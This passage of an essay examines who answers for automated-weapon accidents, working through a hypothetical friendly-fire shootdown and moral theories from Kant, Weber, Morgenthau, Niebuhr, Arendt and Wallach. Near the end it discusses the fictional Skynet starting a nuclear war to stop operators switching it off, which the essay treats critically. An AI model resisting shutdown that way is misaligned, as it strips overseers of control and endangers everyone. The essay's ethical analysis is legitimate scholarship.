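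Killing one's own or allied troops by mistake is usually a matter for national military law, which can punish carelessness. In 2004 the US Air Force found a pilot guilty of dereliction of duty for a bombing that killed four Canadian soldiers in Afghanistan. It reprimanded and fined him.

A state is responsible when its armed forces breach one of its international obligations, even if they acted against orders. The breach generally doesn't have to be intentional, so state responsibility is easier to establish than a war crime. But a reasonable mistake in combat may not be a breach, so a state does not owe compensation for every accident.

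Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants new, broader rules that would impose enforceable duties on states that field unpredictable weapons and make the companies that build them liable. He criticises the text that government experts drafted in 2026 for placing no responsibility on companies. Liability would give manufacturers a reason to deal with reported faults, but it might also discourage them from putting faults in writing. Requiring weapons to record how they select targets would help under any of these rules, because a court can't judge a decision without a record of it.

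### One accident under each view

Suppose a state installs an automatic gun at a base it shares with an ally. The gun follows fixed rules and holds its fire when an aircraft answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. An engineer at the manufacturer discovers that two aircraft answering at once can garble each other's replies, so the gun treats them as if they had not answered. She estimates that this will cause one wrong shot in 5,000 friendly approaches and reports the fault. Her manager schedules a fix for the next software release, eight months away, and does not tell the army.

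The gun passes every official review. It has also handled 500 friendly approaches in tests without a wrong shot, but at the engineer's rate, tests of that length had a 90 per cent chance of missing the fault. The base has 25 approaches a day. Over 100 days, the chance of at least one wrong shot is

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)²⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39 per cent.

One night two allied helicopters return together, and the gun shoots one down, killing its crew of four. The soldier watching the gun has four seconds to intervene, and the screen labels the helicopter "rocket".

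| View | Who answers | To whom | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias | The manufacturer | The families and the army | A gun that did not work as specified |
| Sparrow | The manager and the base commander | The families | Negligence by the manager, and the commander's decision to use a weapon that can go astray |
| Himmelreich | The base commander | The families and the ally | Accepting the risk she knew about, without blame if she judged it well |
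| Floridi | Everyone who contributed, unless there is reason to exempt them | The people harmed | The deaths, whatever each person intended |
| Liability without fault | The state | The families and the ally | Compensation |
| Danaher | The manager | The families | A fault he could have corrected, which was no tragic choice |
| Elish's prediction | The soldier at the screen | Investigators and the public | Not pressing the stop button |
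| Existing criminal law | Possibly the manager | A national court | Recklessness or negligence, but no war crime |
| Castellanos-Jankiewicz's proposal | The state and the manufacturer | The families and the ally | Fielding and building the gun |

There is no responsibility gap here. The manager knew about the fault and could have warned the army with one message, so he meets both conditions in premise 1. The commander could then have spaced out the landings. The manager may not have thought he was taking much of a risk, because one in 5,000 sounds small if you don't multiply it by the number of flights.

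The engineer is harder to judge. She is responsible under Floridi's default, although her report is a strong reason to exempt her. Whether she should have gone over her manager's head depends on whether she knew how many aircraft used the base. The soldier is the least responsible, but is the person newspapers are most likely to name.

Suppose that the gun learned to recognise friendly aircraft from examples, and that nobody had found the fault. Matthias would say that no one is to blame and that society should bear the loss. Sparrow would say that an army should not use such a gun if no one is typically to blame for its mistakes. Himmelreich would still expect the commander to answer for the harm, because she could have foreseen that the gun might make mistakes. The test results support him, because after 500 approaches without a wrong shot, the true error rate could still plausibly be as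 high as one in 170, which would mean about 15 wrong shots in 100 days at this base. The commander and the officials who approved the gun could have worked that out from the test report.

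## Whether good and evil can be told apart by aims or by results

People can agree on who is accountable for a shootdown and still disagree about whether the project behind it was good, because the designers will point to their aim of protecting people and the families of the dead will point to the result.

In *Avengers*, a review in the magazine Philosophy Now, Raffaele Alberto Ventura uses the film about Ultron to raise a more radical doubt. The inventor Tony Stark builds Ultron to defend the Earth, but Ultron turns on him, and Stark's team creates another artificial mind to stop it. Ventura connects this second creation with Ellul's claim that people keep using new technology to repair the effects of the old. He asks what good and evil are if "every good deed can lead to a contrary result", and what the point is of being a superhero.

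### What the question assumes

Ventura leaves his question open. A pessimist might answer it like this:

1. Good aims can lead to harm.
2. Nobody can foresee all the results of an action.
3. Therefore, nobody can tell good from evil.

Both premises are true, but the conclusion follows only if we also assume that an action's actual results alone make it good or evil. Even then, the argument shows only that people can't tell good from evil in advance. A historian could still tell them apart once the results are known.

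People can also judge how risky a project is without knowing how it will turn out. Suppose a careful project has a 1 per cent chance of killing somebody and a careless one has a 40 per cent chance. An army that runs 100 of each should expect about one careful project and 40 careless ones to kill someone, which is enough reason to prefer the careful kind. The pessimist could deny this only by claiming that nothing people do beforehand changes the odds, and NORAD's separate test site is one of many counterexamples to that claim.

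Even perfect foresight would not settle every moral question. In the film Terminator 2, Sarah Connor learns that an engineer, Miles Dyson, will develop the technology behind Skynet, the defence network that nearly wipes out humanity. She sets out to kill him. Phillip Seng (2009), in *The War to End All Wars?*, compares her to Skynet, which sends killers back in time to remove its enemies before they have done anything. Connor is about as sure of the future as anyone could be, but Dyson doesn't know there is a war. She wounds him but can't bring herself to kill him. Few viewers see her hesitation as a mistake, though it would be one if only results mattered.

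### Kant and the consequentialists

Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) argues that only a good will is good without qualification, and that it would keep its full worth even if bad luck prevented it from achieving anything. Kant distinguished a good will from a mere wish by requiring that it use every means in a person's power, so meaning well does not by itself excuse an engineer. The officials who sent Patriot crews a vague warning before the missile strike at Dhahran meant well, but they did not use the data they had.

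Kant judged an act by whether a person could want everyone to follow the principle behind it. Suppose a manufacturer hides a weapon's faults whenever disclosing them might lose it a contract. If every manufacturer did this, armies would stop believing their assurances, and hiding faults would no longer win contracts. By this test, hiding the faults is wrong even if the manufacturer wants to protect soldiers and the faults never hurt anyone. In a 1797 essay, Kant added that a liar is responsible for the lie's consequences, even those that could not have been foreseen.

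Aims are hard to judge in practice because nobody can observe motives directly. Kant himself doubted that people can be certain even of their own. An inquiry can establish what an official knew and did much more easily than why he did it.

Consequentialists judge acts by their results. The consequentialist John Stuart Mill thought that a person's motive matters a lot in judging her character but not in judging whether her act was right. Consequentialists disagree about whether to count the results an act actually has or those it could be expected to have.

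In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson showed what is wrong with counting actual results, using the example of a doctor choosing between three drugs. In a military version, a commander can leave a gun on manual, which will cost one life, or install one of two new programs. One program would cost no lives, while the other would shoot down a helicopter with ten people aboard, and she has no way to find out which is which. The expected loss from picking a program at random is

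0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 lives.

The commander should obviously leave the gun on manual. But one of the programs would have better results, so anyone who judges acts by their actual results has to say that manual is the wrong choice. Defenders of this view reply that they are explaining what makes an act right, not how to choose one, which is consistent but doesn't help the commander decide.

Counting expected results gives her the right advice, but it matters whose expectations count. If the engineers who designed El Paso's gun never thought about falling wreckage, their own estimate of the harm from it was zero. Judging them by that estimate would be absurd, because people could then improve their conduct by thinking less about danger. The estimate has to be one a reasonable person would have made after looking into the matter.

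### Harm that people foresee

Sometimes people know that protecting one group will harm another. In the 13th century Thomas Aquinas discussed a man who kills an attacker to save his own life. Later theologians developed his remarks into the doctrine of double effect, under which people may cause harm that they foresee but do not intend if they meet four conditions:

- The act is permissible in itself, leaving the harm aside.
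- The person intends only the good effect.
- The harm is not the means of achieving the good effect.
- The good effect is important enough to justify the harm.

Suppose an automatic gun destroys mortar shells above a base, but some of the rounds that miss land on a village. Shooting at a shell is permissible. The crew want to protect the base and would prefer every stray round to fall in an empty field. The stray rounds do nothing to stop the shell. The crew therefore meet the first three conditions, and whether they can justify firing depends on how many people it saves and kills. If each interception saves two lives on average and the stray rounds kill one villager in every 100 interceptions, they can easily justify it. If refugees crowd into the village and the rounds start killing two people per interception, they can't, even though their aim hasn't changed.

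Suppose a commander shells the village so that its frightened inhabitants will drive the mortar crews away. His plan depends on the villagers' suffering, so the doctrine forbids it no matter how many lives it would save.

The political philosopher Michael Walzer thought these conditions too easy to meet. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argued that soldiers must also try to reduce the harm they foresee, even if they must accept some risk to themselves. The land-based version of Phalanx, for example, reduces the harm from falling shells by firing ones that destroy themselves in the air if they miss.

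The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson doubted that intentions can decide whether an act is permissible. If a general asks whether he may bomb a factory, he wants to know about the factory and the people living near it. It would be odd to answer that it depends on his intentions, since the same villagers would die either way. But intentions do affect what people do next. If the villagers found shelter, a gun crew that had not meant to harm them would be relieved, while a commander who wanted to frighten them would have to look for another way to do it.

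The doctrine is less useful for most of the accidents in the earlier sections, because nobody foresaw them. We can't use it to decide whether the Navy should have realised that El Paso's gun might fire at a falling wreck.

### Luck and care

In 1976 the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel published papers on what Williams called moral luck. People judge each other for what they do, even though much of it depends on things outside their control. In one of Nagel's examples, a drunk driver swerves onto the pavement. If somebody is standing there, he kills them and will blame himself terribly, but if the pavement is empty, he has only driven badly.

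The USS Gettysburg incident is an unusually good real example because the ship's crew fired at two American jets under the same mistaken belief and hit only one. It is hard to believe that the decision to fire was better in the case where the shot missed.

Many philosophers conclude that luck changes what a person owes and what other people find out about her, since a near miss may never lead to an inquiry, but not how bad her choice was. This view explains the Gettysburg case well, but Nagel thought luck also affects the decisions people face and the character they bring to them. An officer posted to a quiet coast may never face a decision that would expose his carelessness, and nobody chooses all of his own character. Nagel feared that if we excused people for everything outside their control, there would be almost nothing left to judge.

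A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own will feel a regret that a bystander does not, and we would think less of him if he didn't. Williams called this agent-regret. A careful officer whose gun kills a friendly pilot might feel it too, and want to apologise to the family, even if he had not made a bad decision.

The law of negligence asks whether a person's care matched the risk. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, deciding a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour, put this into a formula. A person is careless if she fails to take a precaution when

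B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is how bad that harm would be. In an earlier case Hand had found tugboat owners at fault for not carrying working radios, although hardly any tugs did. An arms manufacturer therefore can't always defend itself by saying that its competitors test just as little.

Suppose two armies install identical guns to protect their bases. Engineers warn both about a fault that gives each gun a 40 per cent chance of shooting down a friendly helicopter with four people aboard in the next year. Army A spaces out its landings, which delays each helicopter by a few minutes and cuts the chance to 1 per cent. Army B does nothing. By Hand's formula, B is careless, because a few minutes' delay per helicopter is a tiny burden compared with the roughly 1.6 deaths it would be expected to prevent (0.39 × 4).

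Then A's gun shoots down a helicopter and B's does not. The chance of this combination is only about 6 in 1,000, but it shows where the standards lead to different judgments.

| Standard | Which army acted worse | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Actual results | A | Its gun killed four people |
| Expected results | B | It accepted 40 times the risk |
| Kant's good will | B | It wanted safety but did not use the means it had |
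| Double effect | B | It had no good reason to accept so large a risk |
| Negligence | B | The precaution was cheap, although nobody can sue without a victim |
| Williams | B | It was more careless, but A's officers have more to regret |

Both armies wanted to protect their bases, so their aims don't distinguish them, and judging them by results would put the blame on the careful army. The important difference is what each army did about a risk it knew about.

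Aims still matter. An Army C might take the same precautions as A because its treaty with an ally requires them, while its commander secretly hopes that the gun will hit one of the ally's helicopters. C's risk is the same as A's, but almost everyone would think worse of C's commander, and the ally would be foolish to trust him with another such gun.

### Weber, Morgenthau and Niebuhr

The armies in this example could do the right thing with little sacrifice, but several political thinkers doubted that people who use force can usually avoid doing wrong.

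In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber accepted much of what worries Ventura. He thought the results of political action regularly contradict its original purpose. His colleague F. W. Förster had maintained that only good comes from good and only evil from evil. Weber replied that the opposite is often true, and that anyone who can't see this is "a political infant".

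He did not conclude that good and evil are the same. He contrasted two attitudes to bad results. Someone who follows an ethic of ultimate ends does what is right, leaves the outcome to God, and blames the world or other people's stupidity if it is bad. Someone who follows an ethic of responsibility accepts that he must answer for the results he could have foreseen.

A person who follows Weber's ethic of responsibility has to allow for people's ordinary failings, and has no right to assume that they will be good or perfect. By this standard, the developers of the Patriot missile system can't blame a shootdown on a tired or badly trained crew, because they should have expected such crews.

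Weber disagreed with Kant about truthfulness. After the First World War, some Germans thought it their duty to publish all the government's documents, especially those that put Germany in a bad light. Weber thought that one-sided publication would inflame people and obscure the truth, and that only a full investigation by neutral people could help. But he offered no consequentialist formula. He held that no ethics can determine when, or how far, a good purpose justifies dangerous means. Under his ethic, a commander must therefore answer for the risk she takes, but she has no rule for deciding how much risk is too much.

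Hans Morgenthau, who fled Nazi Germany and helped found the academic study of international relations, was more pessimistic. *Aristotle, Epicurus, Morgenthau and the Political Ethics of the Lesser Evil* (Molloy, 2009) explains that he thought every political act does somebody an injustice, because selfishness and the desire for power affect all of politics. The best a leader can do is choose the lesser evil, and good motives are not enough for that. Morgenthau thought that Neville Chamberlain probably meant well when he appeased Hitler, but that his policy still helped bring about the Second World War.

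A captain near a busy shipping lane has to choose between leaving an automatic gun on manual, which endangers her crew, and switching it to automatic, which endangers strangers. A consequentialist would say the option with less expected harm is simply right. Morgenthau would recommend the same option but still call it an evil. This can make a practical difference, since a captain who believes she is doing some wrong has a reason to keep looking for a third option. Morgenthau also disagrees with defenders of double effect, because they forbid deliberately killing a few innocent people to save many and his rule seems to allow it.

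The rule is weak because people can make almost anything look like the lesser evil. Molloy quotes the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who thought that nobody knowingly chooses evil, but that people are lured into it because it looks good next to a greater evil. Molloy presents this as a source of Morgenthau's idea, but it also describes an arms race. If officials are frightened enough of what a rival might build, they can justify fielding nearly any weapon first.

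Crisis Magazine's *Neibuhr and Now* quotes the American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr's definitions of two ways in which good people do harm. A choice is tragic if people knowingly do evil for a good cause, as when a state threatens nuclear destruction to keep the peace. A situation is ironic if a hidden defect in a virtue turns it into a vice, or one in a strength turns it into a weakness. The captain's choice is tragic. Patriot's history between the two Iraq wars is closer to ironic, because success in the first war led the Army to cut training that crews needed in the second.

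Niebuhr did not think that irony excuses anyone. In *The Irony of American History* (1952), he argued that people who become aware of the defect must either give up their pretensions or cling to them more desperately, and that clinging to them turns irony into plain evil. This fits the difference between a fault that nobody has noticed and one that a manufacturer is hiding. *The Christian Century* praises him for recognising people's best intentions while still holding them responsible.

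Niebuhr criticised two groups of Americans in a passage that appears in *Niebuhr on the Ethical Use of Power* (Harper's, 2007). Some would give up the responsibilities of power to keep their souls pure, while others would cover up every moral ambiguity in what their country did. A navy would belong to the first group if it refused all automated defences to avoid guilt, because its sailors would suffer the consequences, and to the second if it described every accident as regrettable but blameless.

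### Arendt on action and thoughtlessness

The political theorist Hannah Arendt gave another reason why people can't foresee the results of their actions. According to Lukas Ohly's summary of her theory in *Can and Should Language Models Act Politically?* (2024), to act is to begin something new among other people and break an existing chain of causes. Those people can also begin something new, so nobody who acts can know how it will end. In *The Human Condition* (1958), Arendt named two remedies. People can make promises, which create some certainty about the future, and they can forgive each other for harm they did without knowing what they were doing.

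Weber asked people to look further ahead, while Arendt thought that no amount of foresight would be enough. But the unpredictability she described can also prevent a disaster. The NATO officers who ran Able Archer, for example, showed restraint that Soviet planners could not have counted on.

Ohly argues that a language model can't act in Arendt's sense, because everything it produces results from its program and training data. If so, a machine surprises people for a different reason than a person does. El Paso's gun surprised its crew, but an engineer could have predicted its behaviour from its rules. People therefore can't excuse a machine's behaviour by saying that the future is always open.

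Arendt's better-known idea is the "banality of evil". She attended the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps, and concluded that he was less a monster than a man who did not think about what he was doing. Historians have since found evidence that Eichmann was a committed Nazi, so he may be a bad example of the kind of person Arendt described, though such people may still exist.

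Carnegie Council's *Are We Automating the Banality and Radicality of Evil?* (2023) applies the idea to AI, finding banality in "good people, with good intentions", who are just carrying out their tasks. It adds that AI developers are not like Eichmann, which is obviously right but makes the comparison rather weak. Its example of leaded petrol is more useful. Thomas Midgley, who invented it, solved a real problem with car engines, but he knew that lead was poisonous because it had poisoned him.

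Some people in the military cases can reasonably be accused of thoughtlessness, such as an analyst who accepts a chatbot's conclusion about a ship's cargo without checking it. It is unfair to accuse a Patriot crew of the same thing, because they had a minute to decide and the Army had trained them to trust the system. The people who designed that training did have time to think.

Philosophers still disagree about whether people who mean well can do evil. In *The Government of Evil Machines*, Beltramini (2021) lists Marcus Singer and Hillel Steiner among those who hold that an act is evil only if somebody intends it, and Arendt and Claudia Card among those who think that people who are not evil can do evil acts. Part of the disagreement is about what the word "evil" means. Both sides can agree that carelessness is wrong, and that deliberately bombing a school is worse than bombing it because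 a database was out of date.

### How a defence looks from the other side

The people a weapon is used against may describe its purpose differently from its owner. Weber noted that a movement's opponents claim equally lofty intentions and are just as sincere. *American Ironies*, in First Things, quotes Niebuhr on Americans who expected Asians to be grateful for their help and were hurt to find that Asians considered them imperialists.

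A rival is sometimes right to see a defensive system as a threat. Suppose a country builds a shield that can stop 100 nuclear warheads, and its rival has 1,000. If the rival attacks first, 900 get through, so the shield offers little protection. But if the country with the shield attacks first and destroys 900 of the rival's warheads on the ground, the shield can stop the 100 that are left. Its builders may want only to protect their cities, but the rival can't see their intentions and can work out that the shield would be most useful after a first strike. When President Reagan proposed a missile shield in 1983, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov said that it was an attempt to disarm the Soviet Union.

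The legal duty of care that armed forces owe people can also depend on whether they are targeting them. In 1992 an American appeals court rejected a lawsuit over the deaths on Iran Air Flight 655. It held that in wartime encounters, armed forces owe no duty of reasonable care to the people they direct authorised force against. Under this ruling, the captain's mistake about what he was shooting at also affected the care he legally owed the passengers.

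The objection shows that a good aim is weak evidence for anyone living within range of the weapon, but not that right and wrong depend on which side you are on. Iranians and Americans can agree on how the airliner was flying and on which frequencies the ship sent its warnings. They can use those facts to judge how careful the ship's captain was without first agreeing about American motives in the Gulf.

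### Whether the weapon itself can be evil

In the Terminator films, a machine called Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it starts a nuclear war to stop them. Seng points out that this looks like self-defence, which is how people usually justify going to war. But that justification works only if machines have the same moral status as humans. If Skynet is merely a thing, turning it off violates no right and needs no justification.

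Seng argues that even with that status, Skynet would break the rules of a just war. War has to be a last resort, but Skynet decides on it in a microsecond without trying to negotiate. It kills almost everyone when it might have killed only those who knew about it, and it does not spare civilians. He also suggests that if people programmed it to bomb first, the fault is theirs.

Seng conflates two kinds of moral status, the capacity to do wrong and the capacity to be wronged. A baby has only the second, and the same might be true of a machine. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* recommends that people avoid designing AIs whose moral status is unclear. This would be especially good advice for weapons designers, because an operator who has seconds to shut down a gun should not have to wonder whether shutting it down would kill it.

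Floridi and Sanders (2001), in *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics*, judge evil by the harm to the victim, so an act can be evil even if nobody intended it and nobody deserves blame. Philosophers traditionally distinguish moral evil, such as torture, from natural evil, such as an earthquake. Floridi and Sanders add a third kind for severe and unnecessary harm that comes from artificial agents. In one of their examples, a monitor restarts during an operation because of incompatible software, endangering the patient.

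Floridi and Sanders argue that the harm done by programs that learn or make random choices is artificial evil, distinct from moral evil even though people made the programs. They compare the makers of such programs to parents, as Sparrow does. They do count pollution as moral evil, because it depends directly on what people do. When they wrote in 2001, they thought that physical machines of this kind existed only in science fiction. Drones that learn to recognise their targets have since made artificial evil relevant to war.

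Their most useful observation is that an evil can move from one category to another. Smallpox was once a natural evil, but if someone died of it now, people would ask who had let it happen. Similarly, Patriot's clock error might have counted as artificial evil while nobody knew about it, but once the Army had the Israeli data, any deaths it caused were at least partly a moral matter. "Evil" may not be the right word for the earlier stage, because people normally use it to condemn someone. If there is nobody to condemn, "harm" describes the event just as well.

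Wendell Wallach, an American ethicist, thinks some weapons are wrong whatever they are used for. *Terminating the Terminator* (Wallach, 2013) applies the term *mala in se*, Latin for "evils in themselves", to machines that pick targets and start using force. His other examples are rape and biological weapons. He argues that machines lack empathy and can't distinguish civilians from soldiers or weigh civilian deaths against a military goal. He adds that they can't be held responsible, which is the premise behind the responsibility gap.

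Most of these reasons depend on what machines can do, which may change. If a machine learned to tell civilians from soldiers better than people can, this part of the case would no longer hold, whereas a more accurate biological weapon would still be forbidden. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition* notes that some people expect autonomous weapons to commit fewer atrocities than soldiers and think developing them may be a moral duty. Wallach replies that this is speculation and that war is the wrong place to test it.

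He later narrowed his claim to weapons used for attack. *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Communications of the ACM, proposes the principle that only moral agents should make life-and-death decisions about humans. Systems like Iron Dome would be exempt because they shoot at missiles, which is consistent with the principle since missiles carry no people. But he also expects people to accept autonomous weapons that protect refugees, and those might have to kill attackers. If a weapon is evil in itself, a good purpose shouldn't make it acceptable.

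One of Wallach's own examples shows how difficult it is to decide which weapons are evil in themselves. A walking robot is carrying explosives to a military outpost when the outpost is turned into a makeshift hospital. Wallach would require a person to check the site before the robot explodes. But a cruise missile could also hit the hospital if the outpost changed after launch, and few people call cruise missiles evil in themselves.

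His argument from risk is stronger, and it doesn't depend on the Latin term. Risk is the probability of a failure multiplied by its consequences, so a fault that might be tolerable in a machine gun is intolerable in a submarine that can launch nuclear missiles by itself. He thinks nearly all states could agree to prohibit autonomous nuclear weapons on these grounds, whatever they believe about evil.

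Beltramini doubts that any ethical limits can hold back truly intelligent machines, because somebody will eventually remove the limits. That may well happen, but a limit can be useful even if a few people break it. Wallach points out that when Iraq and Syria used chemical weapons despite the ban, other states did not adopt them in response.
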